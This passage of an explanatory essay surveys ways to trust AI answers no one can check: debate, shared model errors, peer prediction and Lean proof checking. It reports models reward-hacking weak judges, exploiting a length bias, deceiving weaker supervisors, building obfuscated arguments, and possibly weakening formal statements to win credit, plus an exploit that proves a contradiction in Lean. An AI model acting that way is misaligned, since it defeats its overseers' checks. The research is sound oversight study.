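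The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is low. The percentages match 53 right answers out of 92. That gives a margin of error of about ten points, so the true accuracy could be no better than guessing. AI judges had mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

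Confidence was also a weaker guide than in Khan and colleagues' study. After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Anyone who read 85 as an 85% chance of being right would have trusted those judgements too much, although the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident and the ratings were not stated probabilities. The two studies used different questions and debaters, so we can't conclude that stronger debaters made people worse judges. The lack of verified quotations may explain part of the difference.

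In Carro and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of judges voted and gave more weight to confident members. Discussing the debate afterwards made no clear difference.

Those studies used models that had not been trained to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the answer key. Without a critic, the judge gave higher and higher marks while the solutions' accuracy fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers.

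The critic could also exploit the judge's bias towards length. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers could measure the damage because they had the answer key. They think training with debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

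Judging may also become harder as the gap in ability between the judge and the AI widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. At a given gap in ability, overseers succeeded most often with debate, but their success rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half contained the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains what can happen when he doesn't. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors.

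Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of the 600-digit number into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to find the factor, and no known method can do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Alice can then divide that range into ten again, and after six rounds his chance of having picked correctly every time is one in a million.

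This is called an obfuscated argument. Alice has broken a false claim into many steps, none of which looks wrong, and neither side can find the flaw. The judge could run the primality test, but a long argument about an AI system's safety may have no comparable test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also appeared without anyone designing them in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020.

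An answer can therefore hold up under hostile questioning because it is right or because its flaw is too hard to find. It wouldn't help to let Bob win by saying there must be a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about a sound argument.

One way to avoid the problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form people could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But writing everything out loses much of the benefit of narrowing a long argument to one small dispute.

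### Giving the critic probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later paper describes prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

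Consider a single round about Alice's ten ranges. Bob knows that one claim is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that 90% is too low, she scores 1 − 0.9 when the claim is true and 0 − 0.9 when it is false. For a range picked at random, her expected score is:

$$0.9 \times (1-0.9) + 0.1 \times (0-0.9) = 0$$

She gains nothing on average, because she doesn't know which claim is false either. If all ten claims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 each time. Bob can also reject her overall conclusion without naming the false claim, because he estimates that exactly one of the ten is false.

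An honest Alice can win only if she can break her argument into claims that she is able to answer, and if the argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then:

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The number *ρ* should be small. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims only that a majority do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to undermine her claim, so *ρ* = 4. If her conclusion instead depends on 1,000 claims all being true, a 0.1% chance of error in each could overturn it, so *ρ* = 1,000. Repeatedly dividing the argument in half lowers *ρ* to 2 but takes ten levels. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for *d* levels, or about 0.0005 in this case,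 which is a very weak training signal.

The protocol rejects a true argument if Alice has only unstable ways to break it down. This makes the protocol less useful but still safe, because Bob can defeat false arguments with not much more computing than Alice uses. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the six authors later found and fixed the mistake.

The theory provides a sign of successful training that doesn't require an answer key. If training has worked and the conditions hold, Alice's average reward will be above a known threshold and nearly all her answers will be right. But a high reward is good evidence only if Bob has learned to play well, because a poorly trained Bob could let Alice score highly with false arguments.

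The protocol relies on human judgement for its final claims, so Bowkis and colleagues' concern about shared errors applies here too. In the drug example, every study might follow sound procedures but use the same misleading blood test. A judge who examined one study at a time might never learn how much the studies depend on each other.

### When both sides persuade well

AI systems may be able to persuade judges without giving them good reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI systems and human experts tried to change people's minds about British policy issues. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI systems still shifted people's attitudes by 4.6 percentage points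 more than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from giving people more information, faster. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length in another experiment, its advantage over coached elite debaters disappeared. Studies of AI debate also limit length. Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words per argument and Carro and colleagues allowed 100, so their judges may have faced less persuasive pressure than they would have without the limits.

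In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people heard from one persuader at a time, with no opponent, which is closer to consultancy than debate. The results show that an AI system can convince people more effectively than an expert can, so being convinced by a single system is weak evidence that it is right. They do not show whether people's beliefs became more accurate, because the policy questions had no answer key.

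If both sides are equally persuasive, their skill might cancel out. Khan and colleagues' ratings help to show when that would be enough. They give a debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones, on the scale that chess players use. For two copies of the same debater, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{wrong}}-E_{\text{right}})/400}}$$

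The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the debater's rating when defending right answers and its rating when defending wrong ones. If the debater is rated 200 points higher when defending right answers, the judge is right 76% of the time, even if both ratings rise by 500 points. If extra skill helps wrong answers more, until they have the 200-point advantage, accuracy falls to 24%. In the debates about stories, extra skill helped right answers more, but that may depend on having quotations the judge could trust.

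Without the correct answers, nobody can tell from the number of wins whether debate favors the correct side or the incorrect one. When copies of one model argue both sides and researchers assign the sides at random, each copy wins about half its debates whether the judge is right 88% or 12% of the time. The judge's confidence isn't enough to tell either, because an unusually persuasive wrong argument can raise it.

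### Where the judge still has to check

Surviving a debate is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the judge can tell whether the final claim is true and the opponent can find a flaw when there is one. More generally, correct answers have to be easier to defend than wrong ones. How much a debate can help depends on why no one could check the original answer.

When an answer takes too much work to check, debate can reduce that work. Two systems arguing about the price of a used car could narrow their disagreement to a single entry in its service record, which the buyer can look up. Debate is harder to use on a proof that no one can follow. The judge may be able to decide whether the final disputed inference is valid, but only if the debaters can find the mistake and lead the judge to it.

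In a debate about a forecast, the judge may be able to check the final claim and still not settle the question. Two systems might debate whether a drug will work and end up disputing the number of patients in an earlier trial. The judge can check that number but still won't know how the next trial will turn out. Irving and colleagues similarly note that debating a coin toss is useless if no one ever reveals the coin. At best, the debate can show whether a forecast uses the current evidence well.

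Researchers can partly test debate on questions with known answers. They can measure how often judges rule correctly on the final claims, or plant mistakes in sound arguments and count how many the opponent finds. If the opponent misses many of them, an argument that survives its challenges may still be wrong. If it finds nearly all of them, trusting the result on uncheckable arguments still requires assuming that it would find mistakes there equally often. But researchers can plant only mistakes that they understand, and those may be easier to find than mistakes in an argument that nobody can follow.

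## Agreement between separate systems

People become more confident in an answer when several systems give it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people had four tools for checking statistical claims in an article: an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table of the underlying data and a chart builder. They trusted the AI more when several tools agreed and less when the AI's outputs were inconsistent.

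We could define calibrated trust by agreement, giving several independent systems the same questions and trusting each answer to the extent that they agree on it. If their errors really are independent, we can even calculate how accurate each system is without grading any answers.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several doctors misjudges patients, using only the doctors' judgements. The method allows for more than two possible answers and for doctors who make some mistakes more often than others. A simpler case shows why it works.

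Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions. One is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \frac{1 + (2p-1)(2q-1)}{2}$$

A system with accuracy *p* has a margin over guessing of 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect system. Doubling the rate at which two systems agree and subtracting 1 gives the product of their margins. This product doesn't determine each system's accuracy, since an agreement rate of 74% could come from accuracies of 90% and 80%, or from 100% and 74%.

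A third system solves this, because three systems form three pairs, and three agreement rates are enough to find three accuracies. If $A_{12}$ is the rate at which the first two systems agree, and so on, the first system's accuracy *p* satisfies:

$$(2p-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

Suppose the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first system's margin is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second system and 70% for the third.

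The square root could also be −0.8. Three systems with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often, because reversing every answer doesn't change who agrees with whom. Ruling out this solution requires assuming that the systems are mostly better than chance.

If every pair among three systems agrees 82% of the time, each margin is the square root of 0.64, so each system is right 90% of the time. All three will give the same answer to 73% of the questions, and that answer will be right 99.9% of the time. Such agreement would be an excellent basis for trusting answers that no one can check.

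### Three systems with one shared belief

The result changes completely if the systems learned the same view of the subject. Suppose that this shared belief is right on 60% of questions, and that each system reports it 90% of the time and says the opposite otherwise, independently of the other two. Two systems agree when both report the belief or both depart from it, which happens in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. The method again gives an accuracy of 90% for each, but their true accuracy is:

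$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

| | Estimate from agreement | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| One system's answer | 90% | 58% |
| The majority, when one system dissents | 90% | 58% |
| The answer all three give | 99.9% | 60% |

The 90% accurately measures how often each system reports the shared belief, which takes the place of the truth in the calculation. If the shared belief is "yes" as often as the truth is, every pattern of answers is exactly as common as it would be with three independent systems that are right 90% of the time, so no statistical test on the answers could distinguish the two cases. Asking more questions would only make the 90% estimate more precise, and adding a hundred more systems with the same belief would produce a majority that was still right only 60% of the time.

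Comparing more systems can reveal errors that some of them share more than others. If four systems err independently, their four accuracies must account for all six pairwise agreement rates. No set of accuracies can do so if two of the systems are near copies that agree 98% of the time while every other pair agrees 82% of the time. The independence assumption can therefore be partly tested without knowing the right answers, but the test will not detect an error that all the systems share equally.

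### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared errors on questions with known answers, but they have to separate shared errors from shared successes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* points out that two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree at least 81% of the time simply because both are right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although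 Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't show which one.

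Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme cases counted for less. Averaging the models' estimates left the bias about as large as before, though independent biases would have shrunk nearly fourfold. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasting errors are harder to interpret, because even excellent forecasters all miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

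Using models from different developers helps somewhat. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Even so, the 17 models had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters.

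Using models from different families doesn't guarantee different errors, however. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that when models judged claims, the larger Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to the smaller Qwen model's. This was contrary to the paper's prediction that a model from another family would share fewer errors with a Qwen model.

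### Accurate judges with fewer independent opinions

These correlations matter more if they increase as models improve, since people will want to rely on the best models for questions they can't check. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with an answer key. They express the overlap as an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is:

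$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here are the results for several panels on the same 400 comparisons:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
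| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A majority vote of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would be right 98% of the time, but the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right only 93.3% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, because the effective number of judges can't exceed 1/$\bar\rho$, or about 1.8 for this panel. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. The mixed panel has the largest effective number, but its vote was less accurate than the vote of the three strong judges.

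The agreement method would overestimate the accuracy of those three judges. With an accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.56, each pair would agree on about 94% of comparisons. The formula converts that into an accuracy of about 97%, so someone without the answer key would expect fewer than half as many errors as the judges actually make.

Kim and colleagues find that more accurate models make more similar errors, as does *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. In Kim and colleagues' data, this holds even after allowing for shared developers and, where known, architecture and size.

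Part of the increase could come from faulty answer keys. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of comparisons and two judges otherwise err independently. If each judge matches the key 92% of the time, their errors will appear correlated at about 0.43, because many of those errors are correct answers marked wrong. If each matches it only 66% of the time, the correlation will be about 0.02. To the extent that faulty keys explain the results, agreement between strong models is better evidence than it looks. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for each comparison's difficulty for the open models barely changed the strong models' correlation, but they don't identify what causes that correlation.

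Shared errors also distort how one model grades another. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

A researcher can use a small set of trusted answers to measure how much the models' errors overlap and correct for it, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. Applying that correction to uncheckable questions requires the linking assumption that errors overlap to the same extent there. They may overlap more, because no one can correct mistakes about those questions in the books and articles that all the models learned from.

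### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Rewarding agreement also discourages people and systems from reporting what others don't know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a game that pays two people when they label a picture identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by writing just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the exact species.

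Peer prediction tries to fix this by scoring a report by how well it helps predict other people's reports. The score is the increase in the log probability of one person's answer after seeing another's:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{other's answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log P(\text{other's answer})$$

An unusual answer can score high if it helps predict what others say, while an answer that carries no information scores zero.

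Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say a drug will fail, but the experts as a group typically predicted that 25% would say so. Each expert who said it would fail scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each who said it would work scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Honest answers should do well because people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who expects the drug to fail has probably seen evidence that some colleagues have also seen, and so expects more "fail" answers than the group as a whole does.

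These scores encourage people to report what they believe, as a proper scoring rule does, but they can't establish that the belief is true. Take the three systems that agree 82% of the time, and suppose half their answers are "yes". Seeing one system's answer raises the probability that another gives the same answer from 50% to 82%. The average peer-prediction score is then:

$$0.82\log\frac{0.82}{0.5} + 0.18\log\frac{0.18}{0.5} \approx 0.22$$

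It is 0.22 whether the systems are right 90% of the time or share a belief that makes them right 58% of the time.

In most versions, honesty also pays best only if respondents start from the same prior beliefs and expect everyone else to be honest. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than people who received a fixed fee. Studies of the truth serum look better, but in most of them the researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann concludes that those studies mainly show the effect of that claim, which may not be true.

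### A small model that scores larger ones

Language models can take part in peer prediction without understanding the rules, because developers can use the score directly as a training signal. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this approach with three models. Two of them, a source and a target, each answer a question. The third, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is the increase in log probability. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

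Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when all the models share the same prior beliefs, which means no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher expected reward. They also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when prior beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population. Neither theorem rules out several models lying together.

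In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it afterward on peer-prediction scores from an expert model with only 135 million parameters restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training it on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters. The questions had known answers, but the researchers used those answers only to measure the result.

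Qiu and colleagues' most surprising claim is that peer prediction resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on the participants. Honest participants therefore help it more, and deceptive ones do more damage.

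The result is promising, but several of their own tests limit how much trust it can support.

- With one expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the participants. A smaller expert sometimes still favoured honesty when most participants were deceptive.
- Across pairings of experts and participants, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. At the bottom of that range, a coin toss would have done better.
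- Scores and correctness had a weak positive correlation (0.19) with an expert of half a billion parameters and a negative one (−0.16) with an expert of 7 billion.
- By subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive, and the largest in the main deception tests had 27 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues saw similar trends with a smaller model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. A much more capable system that understood the scoring might behave differently.

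The wrong expert can reverse the ranking, so Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. Even then, the scores only rank answers or models. Turning them into a level of trust also requires known answers, as it does with semantic entropy.

### Markets that settle on their last forecast

A prediction market does produce a probability, but normally it can pay its traders only after the event. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market for questions that may never have a known outcome. It works as follows:

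1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else's pay depends on how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one.

If the previous forecast is $p_0$, the new one is $p$ and the final one is $f$, the payment is:

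$$f\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-f)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

A forecaster who raises the probability that a drug is safe from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if the market closes at 70% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 40%. Srinivasan and colleagues use the final forecast as a substitute for the truth because the final forecaster has seen all the others and so has the most information. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, so those paid by score are far enough from the end that they gain little by trying to mislead the final forecaster.

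In a self-resolving market, honest forecasting is an equilibrium if the forecasters are rational, share a common prior, and each has private information that is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. Ordinary prediction markets need much the same conditions for honesty to be profitable, but they pay out according to what actually happens. If every forecaster in a self-resolving market has read the same flawed study, they can all forecast honestly, agree on the wrong probability and be paid for it.

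Lehmann reviews two small experiments with simpler markets of this kind. In one, people predicted the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as people in an ordinary market, but they traded with play money and many failed a test on the rules. In the other, with 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

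A related method has stronger support. In an experiment with 1,284 people, those rewarded for predicting superforecasters' forecasts were almost as accurate as those rewarded for predicting real outcomes. Lehmann notes that participants may have regarded the superforecasters' forecasts as close to the truth, an advantage a market of equals would lack. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, he doesn't yet recommend any for use in science, policy or business.

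### Ten studies with one premise

Studies can share a mistake, just as AI systems can. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, imagine ten AI-written papers that all suggest a new system is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

We can calculate how much such agreement is worth for the earlier example of drug studies that all use the same blood test. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of working, and each favourable study multiplies the odds by four if the test is sound but doesn't change them if it is misleading. Let *s* be the probability that the test is misleading, and let a favourable result from a misleading test be as common as one from a sound test of a drug that works. After *n* favourable studies, the odds that the drug works are:

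$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)\left(\tfrac14\right)^{n}}$$

| Favourable studies | Chance the drug works if the blood test is certainly sound | Chance it works if there is a 10% risk that the test is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 91% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 91% |

With a 10% risk that the test is misleading, the odds cannot exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, however many studies use it. Studies of the same kind add almost nothing after the third. One study that measured survival instead, and was as informative as any one of the others, would raise the probability from 91% to about 98%.

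Readers can look for such premises in each study's methods, but they may miss one that everyone in the field takes for granted. The people who checked the article with four tools have the same problem. If the automatic checker and the chatbot agree, they may have misread the claim in the same way. A chart that the reader builds from the data is a more independent check, but if the dataset is wrong, all four tools can agree on the wrong answer.

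## Proofs that a machine can check and people cannot follow

Adding more tools or studies helps little when they all share a premise. In mathematics, people can sometimes write out an argument so completely that a small computer program can check every step, instead of asking for another opinion. This suggests defining calibrated trust as trust in an answer because a simple, trusted program has checked a certificate for it. A certificate is evidence supplied with the answer that the program can accept or reject by itself. The ability and honesty of the system that produced the certificate don't matter, just as it doesn't matter who filled in a sudoku if every row, column and box is right.

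The proof thousands of pages long, used so far as an example of an uncheckable answer, could be checked this way even if nobody ever understood it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced results that tested this.

### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics in a language that a computer can check. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

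Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first writes a formal statement:

$$\forall a, b:\quad (\exists k,\ a = 2k)\ \text{and}\ (\exists m,\ b = 2m) \implies \exists n,\ a + b = 2n$$

The author then writes a proof, which may contain shortcuts such as "try the usual rules of arithmetic". Lean's elaborator, a large program, expands these into a complete derivation in a minimal language, called a proof object. Here the proof object includes the value *n* = *k* + *m* and the law by which 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows a permitted rule and that the derivation ends in the formal statement. If the proof object gave *n* = *km* instead, the kernel would reject it.

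Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about the business but can tell whether the accounts add up. Mistakes in the elaborator do no harm, because they produce proof objects that the kernel rejects. The same goes for an AI system that writes proofs by guessing.

The length of a proof also matters much less than the length of unaided reasoning, because a kernel without bugs checks the millionth step as reliably as the first. In unaided reasoning, even rare mistakes add up over many steps.

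### What people still have to trust

A proof that passes the kernel settles the intended question only if several other things hold:

| What people have to trust | How it could fail | How they can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A bug lets an invalid step through | Run separately written kernels on the same proof object |
| The axioms | The proof uses an extra assumption that is false | List every axiom the proof uses |
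| The match between the formal statement and the intended one | The theorem is true but isn't the one people wanted | Have experts read the statement and the definitions in it |

Together these make up the linking assumption. Unlike the earlier assumptions, it doesn't concern the AI system's accuracy, and people can test it without following the proof.

Lean's kernel has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But all the versions implement the same logic, so their agreement would not reveal a flaw in that logic, just as agreement between AI systems does not reveal an error they share.

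The security company Trail of Bits found a way to abuse axioms to prove a contradiction in Lean, which it describes in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The method uses a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the function returns an empty text according to Lean's logic, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A command called native_decide lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so a user could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction, the user could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The command had added an axiom, which anyone could see in the proof's list of axioms beside Lean's three standard ones.

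Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. The twin prime conjecture is that, for every number *N*, there is a prime *p* larger than *N* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. If someone formalises it but forgets the words "larger than *N*", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove the resulting statement, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof. People make such mistakes by accident, but an AI system that gets credit for every accepted proof is rewarded for finding them. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it.

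A formal library may also leave out the subject of the paper it accompanies. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lean has checked every implication in the paper, but the paper acknowledges that the Lean library contains no Navier–Stokes object, only theorems about sequences and functions of time. Readers have to judge for themselves whether those theorems apply to fluids.

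### Referees who were 99% sure

Mathematicians had trusted computers with proofs long before 2026. In 1976, they proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, by using programs to check thousands of cases. Anyone who accepted the proof had to trust programs written just for it. Confidence in the proof grew slowly, and by 2005 there was also a formal proof.

The Kepler conjecture is that no way of packing spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. According to Xataka, a panel of twelve referees said after four years that they were 99% sure the proof was right. Hales wanted more certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to have a machine check the proof, which took until 2014.

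In 2020, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he still had doubts about it. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team that checked it made only minor corrections, and its members verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

In each case people wrote the argument first, and the machine confirmed something that experts already largely believed. The order has since changed.

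### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a family of known ones, have real part ½. The zeros are closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional write-up.

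The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published on 12 November:

- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge had no chance to weaken it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
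- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they never accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. This largely rules out a flaw shared by all the kernels. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source could not interfere. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland at MIT found that the main theorems rely only on the three standard axioms, which rules out the trick with compiled code.

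The proof was much longer than it needed to be. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge conceded that the code was "full of garbage" and that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), colleagues at Anthropic published a version on 25 November that also passed the checks, with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

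Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page account of the argument with the help of several AI systems, but it is incomplete. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis. Before awarding a prize, it requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December it had not decided whether to award this one, and its president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing*, 2026). Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* relays a Financial Times story that also describes the result as not yet widely recognised. This does not contradict the certificate, because a kernel can accept a proof that mathematicians have not yet recognised.

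### A certified theorem and an uncertified paper

OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium problem on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a smooth force acting on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time, although its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise it in Lean.

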